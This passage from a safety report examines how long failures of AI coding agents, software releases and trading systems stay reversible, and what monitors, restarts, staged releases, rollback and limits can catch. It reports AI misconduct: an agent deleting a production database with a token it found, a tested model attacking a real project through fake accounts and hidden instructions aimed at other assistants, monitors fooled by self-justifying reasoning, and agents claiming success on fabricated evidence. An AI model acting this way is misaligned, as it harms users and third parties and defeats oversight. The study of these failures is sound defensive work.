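Access to the requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising detection from 3% to 22%. It helped little with obstacles in the environment, where detection rose from 38% to 42%, because those failures show in the agent's behaviour. A filter for coding agents therefore needs the user's requirements as well as a record of the agent's actions, and even with both it misses most failures.

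*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly missing information loses its value to an agent. The researchers removed a necessary detail from a task and supplied it partway through. When the detail concerned the goal, agents that never received it solved 40% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. Agents that received it 10% of the way through solved 78%, almost as many as with complete instructions. Those that received it 30% of the way through solved 50%, and by 70% of the way through, the detail no longer helped.

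These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so a tenth of the way through means the first or second action. Details about which data to use still helped somewhat if they arrived by about halfway. Agents that received them at 90% did worse than agents that never received them (25% against 33%), perhaps because a late correction disrupts work without leaving time to redo it. The groups of tasks were small, so the order of these results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

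A visible sign of failure doesn't guarantee a correction either. Zhao and colleagues found that error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs. But agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, while only 37% of failed runs had a response before lock-in. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 95 failures of multi-agent systems. An agent detected the fault in a third of them, but no response removed the faulty state.

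After lock-in, only 18% of the failed runs ended quickly. In another 24%, the agent mainly tried to fix the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all the steps agents wasted after lock-in. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent at some point claimed success based on fabricated evidence, usually at or after lock-in. An agent's own report is thus least reliable once the task is lost, so relying on it can lengthen the detection lag.

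### Restarting an agent from the middle of its run

Labels written in hindsight depend on the judgement of whoever reads the record. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead measured an agent's remaining chance of success. Their agents tried to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests. The main agent used the model Qwen3.6-27B and had at most 100 steps per task.

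The researchers took a failed run and rebuilt the sandbox exactly as it was after a given step. They then gave the agent the record up to that step and let it continue. A language model picks its words partly at random, so each continuation can turn out differently. The share of continuations that succeed is an estimate of

V(h_t) = P(success | h_t, with B − t steps left)

where h_t is the history up to step t and B is the limit of 100 steps. Repeating this at many steps gives a curve. It starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero, because the run failed. If the rate was 50%, the losses along the way, minus any recoveries, add up to 50 percentage points.

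Here V is what the same agent would achieve on average if it carried on, whereas the car's V assumed the best possible effort. The agent's V can therefore be close to zero even when a better programmer would still fix the bug easily.

Shen and colleagues also use the curve to define the point of no return more strictly. They certify a step as a point of no return if they can be 95% confident that the chance of success is at most 15% there and at every later step. If all 24 continuations from a step fail, the upper limit on the chance of success is about 10%, so the step meets the threshold. One success raises the limit to 19%, which is too high.

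The method requires many continuations, 331 per failed run on average. It also provides little information about tasks that the agent almost always or almost never solves, so the researchers used only tasks that it had solved in two to six of eight attempts, which left 21 of 150. They discarded about a quarter of the runs they tried to rebuild because these didn't replay exactly. All 47 failed runs they studied had a certified point of no return.

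### Sudden and gradual loss

In 17 of the 47 runs, a single drop made up at least half of the total loss. Shen and colleagues call these failures cliffs. In one of them, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in Matplotlib, a charting library. At step 5 it read the relevant part of the code, and 9 of 32 continuations from there succeeded. At step 6 it decided the cause must be in another part of the code and searched for the file. None of the 32 continuations from that point succeeded.

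The search changed nothing in the sandbox. The agent lost the task by adopting a wrong explanation, which it followed in every continuation. A filter that checks actions for harm would correctly allow the search, because the same command is harmless in most other runs.

The other 30 failures, which the paper calls erosion, were gradual and can't be explained by any single step. In a run on the mathematics library SymPy, six of eight continuations succeeded after step 5. The chance of success then declined over more than twenty steps as the agent pursued a mistaken idea about one function, and the run reached the point of no return at step 28.

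Across all 47 runs, the largest drop typically came 28% of the way through, and the certified point of no return followed a median of six steps later. In 35 runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. Some of the later losses reflect the step limit rather than a mistake, since an agent with ten steps left may fail because it has too few steps to finish.

### Judges who mark the wrong step

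To act on these losses, a controller would need to find them without running hundreds of continuations. Shen and colleagues gave the complete records to four strong OpenAI language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and asked each for the earliest mistake. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step, defined here as the step with the largest drop.

That number understates the judges' accuracy, because the target is itself uncertain. In repeated simulations, the researchers' own method found the exact step only 28% of the time. A second comparison avoids this problem by measuring the chance of success just before and just after each step a judge had marked. For about two thirds of the marked steps, the chance didn't fall. The two GPT-6 judges also found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

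People find the task difficult too. A human annotator in the same study was much less inclined to find fault with successful runs, but of the ten steps the annotator marked that the researchers could test, five showed no drop in the chance of success. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) asked three people to mark where someone should interrupt a coding agent during a 56-action run. They had identical instructions, but no action was marked by all three, and their agreement was barely better than chance. This was a single run, but it suggests that human labels would be a weak basis for training a filter to decide when to intervene.

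### What a restart gains

Shen and colleagues used the curves to calculate how restarting would affect success rates. They defined the restart point as the first step at which starting over with the remaining steps is at least ten percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. The table shows the expected success rate for a random run on the tasks they studied.

| When the agent starts again | Expected success |
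| --- | --- |
| Never | 44% |
| At the restart point | 57% |
| At the largest drop | 56% |
| At the certified point of no return | 53% |
| Always at step 10 | 37% |
| At the mistake a judge marked | 36–41%, depending on the judge |

The 13-point gain depends on the generous assumption that a controller using the curves would never restart a run that was going to succeed. The researchers assumed this because they had curves only for failed runs. The judges and the fixed rule were evaluated without this assumption, and they restarted runs that would have succeeded, losing those successes.

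The study also included 240 real restarts across the 30 runs that had a restart point. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a predicted 45% for restarting and 26% for continuing. In 13 of the 30 runs, the restart point was step 0, where restarting can't help because the agent hasn't done anything yet. The predicted advantage in those runs came from chance variation in the estimates. With a weaker agent, restarting at the restart point gained only five percentage points. These figures give a rough estimate of how much an excellent warning would help, but no monitor could produce one by running hundreds of continuations during every task.

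### When a correct warning helps

Real monitors raise false alarms, which can stop runs that would have succeeded. Interrupting at every mistake would be a poor rule, because 71% of the successful runs in the study by Zhao and colleagues contained at least one error that the agent then corrected. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, derive a simple condition for when intervening does more good than harm.

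Let p be the share of runs that would fail without intervention. Let r be the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

An intervention increases the number of successful runs only if p, the share of runs that would fail without it, is greater than d/(r + d), where r is the share of failing runs it rescues and d is the share of good runs it spoils. Suppose it rescues 30% of failing runs and spoils 10% of good ones. The threshold is 0.1/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.25. If 20 of 100 runs would fail, the intervention rescues 6 and spoils 8, for a net loss of 2. If 40 would fail, it rescues 12 and spoils 6, for a net gain of 6.

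Intervening when a critic predicts failure can make an agent perform worse, even if the critic is accurate. Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic that rated a failing run as riskier than a successful one 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, this cut the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to at most 38%. This drop came from interventions in the first two steps, which often made an agent abandon an answer that was already correct.

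The same critic helped in a household simulation where the model Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. In a trial with 50 tasks, intervening rescued about 12% of the failing runs and spoiled 56% of the successful ones. With those rates, the rule predicts a gain when more than 82% of runs fail, as they did here. In the full test, the success rate rose by up to 2.8 points. The paper recommends running such a trial before turning on an intervention, because the rescue rate (r) and the spoiling rate (d) depend heavily on the agent.

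The rule uses the failure rate of a whole group of tasks, but it also works for just the runs that trigger an alarm, if r and d come from those runs. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides the necessary numbers for coding agents. Its monitor is a small language model that reads the problem and the agent's latest eight steps. At the monitor's most sensitive setting, 58.8% of its alarms were correct. The researchers compared two responses to the same alarms, restarting from scratch and restarting with the old attempt's code edits available.

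| Response to an alarm | Bad runs rescued | Good runs spoiled | Threshold | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | – | 66.6% |
| Start from nothing | 20.2% | 27.5% | 58% | 66.8% |
| Start again with the old edits available | 28.9% | 8.8% | 23% | 71.8% |

The thresholds in the table follow from the rule. The monitor's alarms were correct 58.8% of the time, barely above the 58% threshold for starting a new agent from scratch, and this gained almost nothing. Keeping the edits lowered the threshold to 23%, so the same monitor became useful without predicting any better. The new agent could inspect the edits and apply or ignore them, which limited the damage from false alarms.

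The timing of the handover also mattered. It spoiled 8.8% of good runs when Wang and colleagues let the old agent finish its current round of edits first, and 18.8% when they stopped it immediately. A fallback for a coding agent, like an emergency manoeuvre in a car, works better if it starts from a stable condition. The version that waited used 44% more tokens than running the agent once.

### Too early to predict, too late to restart

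A tighter budget can reverse the result. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 runs by coding agents and tested several predictors on the first 20,000 tokens of each run, including a small neural network adapted from the monitor of Wang and colleagues. The predictors could partly distinguish hard tasks from easy ones. But given one successful and one failed attempt at the same task, they picked the successful one only about half the time.

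Srinivasan and colleagues then calculated what would happen if the old and new attempts had to share a fixed number of tokens and the new one started from scratch. Letting the first attempt continue solved more tasks at a lower cost in 216 of 224 comparisons. With one agent and a limit of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 28.7% of the tasks, while restarting the half of the runs that looked worst solved 20.7%. Each new attempt had only 55,000 tokens left and had to explore the code again.

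Prediction improved only slightly later in the run. By 60,000 tokens, the main predictor picked the successful attempt 56% of the time in the largest group of runs, and only 23% of those runs were still going. When a restart would still discard little work, there is little evidence for deciding whether to restart. Zhao and colleagues found the same conflict between the recovery window and the first visible sign.

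The conflict is even clearer in agents that research questions on the web. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked such agents to state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the final step was higher in a successful run than in a failed one 85% of the time on average. Halfway through, no signal they tested exceeded 60% on the same comparison. Early confidence often refers to a line of search that the agent later abandons for another. In the experiments, letting a run finish and retrying if its final confidence was low worked better than intervening partway through.

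Waiting until the end is sensible for a task in a sandbox, where the worst result is a failed task and some wasted computing time, and nobody outside has seen the first attempt. A safety filter would also have to weigh the two kinds of error differently. The rule of Vasudev and colleagues gives equal weight to rescuing a run and spoiling one. If preventing one harm is worth spoiling ten tasks, the filter should intervene once p × 0.3 × 10 exceeds (1 − p) × 0.1, which lowers the threshold in the earlier example from 25% to about 3%.

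However, that calculation assumes the intervention still rescues 30% of the bad runs. After a true point of no return, r is zero and the threshold is d/d, or 100%, however serious the harm is. In a sandbox, r stays above zero until the end because the researchers can erase everything the agent has done. If the agent's code has been released, a second attempt may produce a better version, but it can't undo what the first version has already done.

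## Deployed software that acts after its author has stopped

Released software keeps running after its author has stopped work, often on machines the author can't reach. Researchers can't restore the computers of people who have installed an agent's code to an earlier state, as they can with a sandbox. Whether anyone can still prevent or repair any harm the software causes depends on when the harm appears and who can reverse it.

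### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single request, which deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

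The harm was visible in the request, which contained the command "volumeDelete". A check that looked only one step ahead could have stopped it if the request had been required to pass through that check. Crane had given the agent rules against destructive commands, but nothing enforced them. The agent sent its request straight to Railway's API, which programs use to send Railway commands, and the API carried out any request with a valid token. Crane therefore argues that the API and the tokens should enforce such limits. The check would also need information on which volumes hold live data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

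At first, the loss looked permanent. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer. That Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

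Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data back. He explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster.

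Crane could not reverse the deletion once the request was made, but Railway could still restore the data three days later. A customer could hardly have counted on such a recovery. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee had told someone who deleted a volume through the API on 13 April that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The recovery also came too late for the rental firms' Saturday bookings.

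Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but its API didn't. Abdelwahab reports that the same delay now applies everywhere and that Railway also delays the deletion of backups. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample. The delay gives less protection over a weekend, because a deletion made at 18:00 on Friday becomes final at 18:00 on Sunday, 15 hours before the office opens at 09:00 on Monday.

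### Seventy-eight minutes and ten days

CrowdStrike could withdraw the update that caused the July 2024 failure, but it could not undo the effects. The company's Falcon sensor monitors Windows computers for attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensor small files that describe new patterns of attack.

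According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the file crashed about 8.5 million computers.

Computers that came online after 05:27 were safe. But many that already had the file crashed each time they restarted, which TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* calls reboot loops. A computer in such a loop may not stay on long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) shows that more than 97% of the usual number of sensors were online by 24 July. The figure reached about 99% on 29 July, ten days after the release. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

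CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the underlying defect to a sensor version that became generally available on 28 February, almost five months before the crashes. This version introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the code that evaluated the patterns received only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm at first, because every pattern accepted any value in the 21st field and the sensor never had to look it up. One of the patterns released on 19 July required a specific value there. The sensor looked for a 21st value, read invalid memory and crashed Windows.

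CrowdStrike had checked the file before releasing it, but the file passed because the validation program was written on the assumption that the sensor would receive 21 values. That number was wrong, and this error about a single property of the sensor meant that the check failed the second condition from the car example, which requires a correct model.

If the sensor's release counts as the action that caused the failure, the recovery window was 142 days and the detection lag was practically zero. The second insulin dose, by contrast, had almost no recovery window and a detection lag of more than two and a half hours. CrowdStrike had plenty of time to prevent the crash but no sign that it needed to. On the day of the crash, once its engineers knew what to look for, they wrote a check for the number of fields.

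### A code change that someone had to accept

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, but the change doesn't affect the software until a maintainer accepts it. In July 2026, this requirement stopped an attack by an AI agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which AISI measured how well seven models could break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

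*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the most serious case. Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a real project, then created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it. It also used hidden instructions to try to trick other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

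No technical barrier stood between the submission and the project's users. AISI was not monitoring the runs in real time. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on 28 July only because its general security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic. It ended every run within an hour of that alert, but it still had to work with GitHub, which hosts the project, to clean up what the agents had left online. One agent had left accounts and instructions for others working on the same task, and later agents found and used them. The institute concluded that in several cases the margin of safety had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance.

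Publishing a software package may not involve such a reviewer. In a separate evaluation, another Mythos 5 agent published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before PyPI removed it, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*. One of these systems exposed login credentials, which the agent used to get into a security company's infrastructure, and removing the package couldn't undo that exposure.

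Asking the model whether its next action is harmful would be a cheaper safeguard than a human reviewer. Järviniemi and colleagues tested how well the model's answers matched its behaviour. They replayed the attack in a simulator from just before the submission and added evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. It took about four such additions before Mythos 5, when asked directly, answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the notes also contained a section with an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

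Asking the agent the direct question would therefore have worked better than trusting it to act on what it knew, but with the evidence in the original run, it would often have answered wrongly. Reading the agent's reasoning has a similar weakness. Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that its targets were simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can mislead a monitor. They cite Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident, in which the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning appeared to justify it.

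### Staged release

Reviewers and validators miss some faults, so engineers also limit how many machines a fault can reach. In a staged release, they send an update to a small share of machines, watch them for a while and then widen the release in steps. If they see a problem, they stop the release and withdraw the update. CrowdStrike adopted this method for its pattern files after the crash.

Unlike a safety filter, a staged release doesn't require predicting what the update will do. Developers install the update on some machines first, accepting that those may fail, so that they can stop the release before it reaches the rest. This works only if the failure shows up before everyone has the update.

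Suppose engineers release an update to a million machines in stages. It goes to 1% of them at first, 10% after a day, half after three days and all of them after a week. The engineers stop the release as soon as the first machine fails.

| Time from installation to failure | Machines with the update at the first failure |
| --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 10,000 |
| 2 days | 100,000 |
| 5 days | 500,000 |
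| 30 days | 1,000,000 |

In a staged rollout, a fault that appears two hours after installation reaches only the first 10,000 machines, but one that takes 30 days to appear passes every stage. By the time it shows up on the first machines, the last ones have had the update for 23 days.

CrowdStrike's two releases fit this pattern. The July file caused crashes almost at once. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the affected machines first and withdrawn it just as quickly, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike did release the February sensor in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. These stages didn't reveal the defect because it had no effect until a later file required the 21st value.

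A staged release can still help with a slow fault if the delay starts at installation. In the example, the first 10,000 machines fail on day 30, another 90,000 on day 31, 400,000 on day 33 and the last 500,000 on day 37. Engineers who find the cause within a day can save 99% of the machines, as long as removing the update also removes the danger. This advantage disappears if a date or an outside event triggers the fault, because all the machines then fail at the same time.

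Rare faults can also go undetected. Suppose a fault crashes one machine in 100,000 each day. If 10,000 machines get the update first, there is about a 90% chance that none crashes on the first day. Once a million machines have the update, about ten crash every day. Engineers can catch such a fault by watching ten times as many machines or watching for ten times as long, because both give the same number of machine-days. But extra machines don't help with a fault that takes 30 days to develop, because none of them will have run the update that long. Engineers can set a test machine's clock forward to look for faults tied to a date, but this doesn't reproduce damage that builds up over a month of use.

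Watching the first machines for a month before releasing a file to the rest would be a difficult remedy for a security company to adopt. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024) reports that the company's files change several times a day in response to new methods of attack. The wait would leave most customers without each new file's protection for that month.

Staging also requires many similar targets. PocketOS had one production database, so there was no first 1% on which to try the deletion.

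### Rolling back code and data

If a stage goes wrong, engineers usually roll back, which means reinstalling the previous version. This restores the program but does not undo the new version's changes to the data.

For example, suppose a new version of a booking program splits each customer's name into a first name and a surname, saves these in two new database columns and deletes the old column. If engineers then reinstall the previous version, it fails because the old column is missing. To keep rollback possible, the new version has to fill in both the old and the new columns until engineers are sure they won't need to go back. They can then choose when to delete the old column, after which they can no longer roll back.

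A delayed fault makes this harder because the data keeps changing. Suppose an update adds the wrong tax to 1,000 invoices a day and nobody notices for 30 days. Reinstalling the previous version corrects future invoices but leaves 30,000 wrong ones. Restoring a backup from before the update would remove those, but also every valid record added since. The company has to correct the invoices one by one, which requires a record of which ones the faulty version produced.

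Customers may also have paid some of these invoices already. A refund offsets the payment with a new transaction rather than undoing it. Engineers call this compensation. It isn't always possible, as the trading firm Knight Capital found after a faulty deployment in 2012.

### Undo for agents

Developers of AI agents have begun to build similar features, but few systems have them yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. The ability to undo effects outside the agent's own system, such as a payment, was the rarest.

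*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a program can always reset an agent's context by deleting the latest part of the text, but can reverse the agent's changes to the world only if a suitable opposite action exists. Even then, that action may need information that the original action destroyed. For instance, no command can rebuild a deleted database without a record of what it contained.

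*CoAgent* (2026), a system for several agents working at the same time, divides every tool into three parts. The first runs just before the action and saves whatever is needed to reverse it, such as a full copy of the database. The second carries out the action, and the third can reverse it. A few tools, such as external email and payments, have actions that cannot be reversed. The system holds back calls to these tools until every agent ahead in the order has finalised its work, so that no conflict with that work can require a reversal.

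Another approach is to let the agent finish a group of actions before any of them has external effects. *Cordon* (2026) treats the group as a transaction, a database term for a set of changes that happen together or not at all. The agent can change local files, but its emails and other external actions wait in a queue. The system then checks the whole group against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policy. If the group passes, the system keeps the file changes and carries out the queued actions; otherwise, it restores the files and discards the queue. The agent's change in the open-source project also had to wait for approval.

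In the PocketOS case, a system like this could have kept the deletion in the queue and checked it together with the rest of the task, provided the agent couldn't reach Railway directly. It would have helped less with the CrowdStrike file, which passed its check because the check was wrong. Once the system has sent something out, *Cordon* can only record it or arrange compensation.

Some systems carry out a group of actions and then decide whether to keep it. *POLAR* (2026) describes one called STRATUS, which records its agents' actions so that an undo agent can reverse them. STRATUS uses a severity score to decide whether to keep or reverse each group, so a harm that hasn't affected the score when it decides stays in place. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a rollback that starts when a tool's response reveals an unintended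 effect, so it also depends on the effect being visible at that point.

All these systems need advance information about which actions they can reverse. *Revisable by Design* treats reversibility as fixed by the tools a task uses, so developers could work it out before the agent starts. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested recovery with files, Git, a database and three web browsers. They found that reversibility also depended on what the system had saved beforehand, what had changed since and which recovery route they chose.

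Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 agent tools into five levels of reversibility, using rules that take a call's arguments into account. Many tools have developer labels meant to warn of destructive effects. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, these labels implied a different level from the one in their draft list. The list is itself uncertain, since it matched only 75 of the 148 ratings that an AI-assisted reviewer approved.

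Even so, the levels were useful for deciding when to ask a human. In 29 recorded runs, the researchers could trace an attack to a particular action. A guard based on their levels would have required approval for that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that only distinguishes reading from writing. The guard added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. *Parallax* (2026) likewise recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems, and saving the state of the agent's own system before destructive actions on it.

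The saved state also has to last until someone notices the problem. *CoAgent* deletes its copies when the agent's session commits, on the assumption that nobody will want to undo the work after that. If an agent removes a table that the accounts department uses only at the end of the month, the session may have committed weeks before anyone misses the table.

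## Automated trading and payments that settle

A company can't undo a trade by restoring a backup, as it can with its own database, because someone else now owns the shares or the money. To get rid of an unwanted purchase, it has to sell at whatever price the market then offers. Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million this way on 1 August 2012.

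### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure to SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the customer's order was complete.

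In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On that server, the flag still activated Power Peg. Installing the code in stages didn't reveal the mistake, because no orders would carry the flag until the programme started.

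The first sign came at 8:01 on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began sending staff emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the opening. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending small orders for each customer order it received, however many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back.

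Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Customer orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

A rollback helps only when the fault is in the new version. Knight's fault was in the old version, so the rollback spread it from one server to eight. If customer orders were distributed evenly across the servers, the problem could have grown up to eight times as fast. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the orders whichever version was at fault, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to do this. Disconnecting would still not have been a safe stop, because Knight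 would have kept the shares it had already bought and the obligations from those it had sold.

### Ordinary trades that add up

The average trade was for about 99 shares and eventually cost Knight about $115, so a limit on the size of each order would hardly have helped. Knight did have a price limit, which kept an order within 9.5% of the best price on offer when SMARS received it. But the limit didn't apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened, for the opening auction, and it wouldn't have blocked trades close to the market price anyway.

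A limit on the total would have worked much better. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a position limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to any system that could block orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have triggered after about one second. Knight relied on a monitoring screen that showed positions only after the trades. The screen didn't display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

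Some trading groups at Knight had position limits that ignored orders sent but not yet carried out. Suppose the limit is $2 million and a trader holds $1.5 million of shares, with buy orders for another $1 million outstanding. A check that counts only current holdings would pass a further order for $400,000, and the trader could end up with $2.9 million. This is the same mistake as ignoring insulin on board, and it can be fixed the same way, by counting each order from the moment it is sent.

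The loss from such a fault is roughly

loss = trades per second × loss per trade × seconds until someone stops it

Knight made about 1,480 trades a second at an average loss of $115, or $170,000 a second. This assumes every trade loses the same amount, but a trader who keeps buying pushes the price up. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved over 10%. If the loss per trade grows in proportion to the position, the total loss grows with the square of the time. The table shows both calculations, each fitted to the actual loss of $460 million.

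| Time until someone stops the orders | Same loss on every trade | Loss per trade grows with the position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | $1.7 million | $6,000 |
| 1 minute | $10 million | $230,000 |
| 10 minutes | $102 million | $23 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | $460 million |

The point of no return depends on how large a loss counts as failure. If the threshold is $50 million, Knight passed it after about 5 minutes in the first version and 15 minutes in the second. A person might disconnect the system in that time if they were authorized to do so before finding the cause. Keeping the loss below $1 million in the first version would require stopping the orders within six seconds, which only an automatic limit could do reliably.

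### Who sets the limits

US brokers already had to set such limits. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) had introduced the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) for any broker that trades directly on an exchange or lets others trade through its connection. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

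The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to reject orders that look like duplicates and orders whose price or size is inappropriate, either individually or over a short period. They must also reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset limit on total credit or capital. The rule contains no figures, so brokers must choose sensible limits themselves.

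The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer whose trading program goes wrong can't raise its own limit. A broker may let a customer that is also a registered broker run certain regulatory checks, if that customer knows the final client better. This exception doesn't cover the financial limits. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

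A gate can enforce a cap on the total, as with the office agents' payment limits, without forecasting the market or diagnosing the fault. At Knight, a cap could have blocked the orders while the technicians were still looking for their source.

Limits designed in response to a particular accident protect less than broader ones. In October 2011, a Knight Capital trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed the system involved and added a check of the test data to a list. The SEC criticised the firm for not considering whether its controls would stop erroneous orders from any system.

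Even a good limit restricts only the exposure of one broker and its customers. A hundred brokers could each stay within their limits and still cause a crash together by selling the same shares.

### Halting the market

An exchange can respond to such a combined effect because it sees trading from all brokers. It can call a trading halt, which suspends trading in one stock or the whole market, usually after a sharp move in prices. Because the exchange imposes the halt, a trader's faulty program can't ignore it. The halt works even if the exchange doesn't know who caused the move or why.

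A halt triggered by a price move comes after some of the damage. If the exchanges had paused every stock that moved 10% on the morning of Knight's failure, they would have paused the 37 stocks the SEC singled out, but probably not most of the other 117 that Knight was trading by mistake. A lower threshold would catch more faults but also interrupt more ordinary trading.

A halt also doesn't reverse earlier trades. Exchanges can separately decide to cancel some trades at obviously wrong prices. Unless those trades were cancelled, Knight would still have had its positions, and it couldn't have sold them on the exchange until trading resumed. A halt wouldn't have changed the prices other people had already paid or received either. The SEC found that some got worse prices because of Knight's trades and others got better ones.

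### Settlement and the time before it

A trade or payment begins with an instruction and ends with settlement, when the money or shares change hands. Settlement is final once the sender can no longer revoke it. The recipient can then ship goods or spend the money without worrying that the payment will be reversed. If a bank reversed a payment after the recipient had passed the money on, it might have to reverse several later payments too.

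People therefore decide when a payment becomes final, and they can change that point. A holding period delays it so that someone has time to check. But a delay before settlement doesn't always allow cancellation. Share trades often settle a day or more after they are made, and a trader normally can't back out in the meantime. Once a payment is final, getting the money back usually depends on the recipient's cooperation or a court.

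Since 30 October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have been allowed to hold payments for longer when they suspect fraud. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains the conditions. The firm must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer by the end of the first business day after it receives the payment order. It can then hold the payment until the end of the fourth.

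For an order that arrives on a Monday, these deadlines are Tuesday and Friday, and for one that arrives on a Friday, they are the following Monday and Thursday. The window can't run out over a weekend, whereas the 48 hours Railway allows for deletions can.

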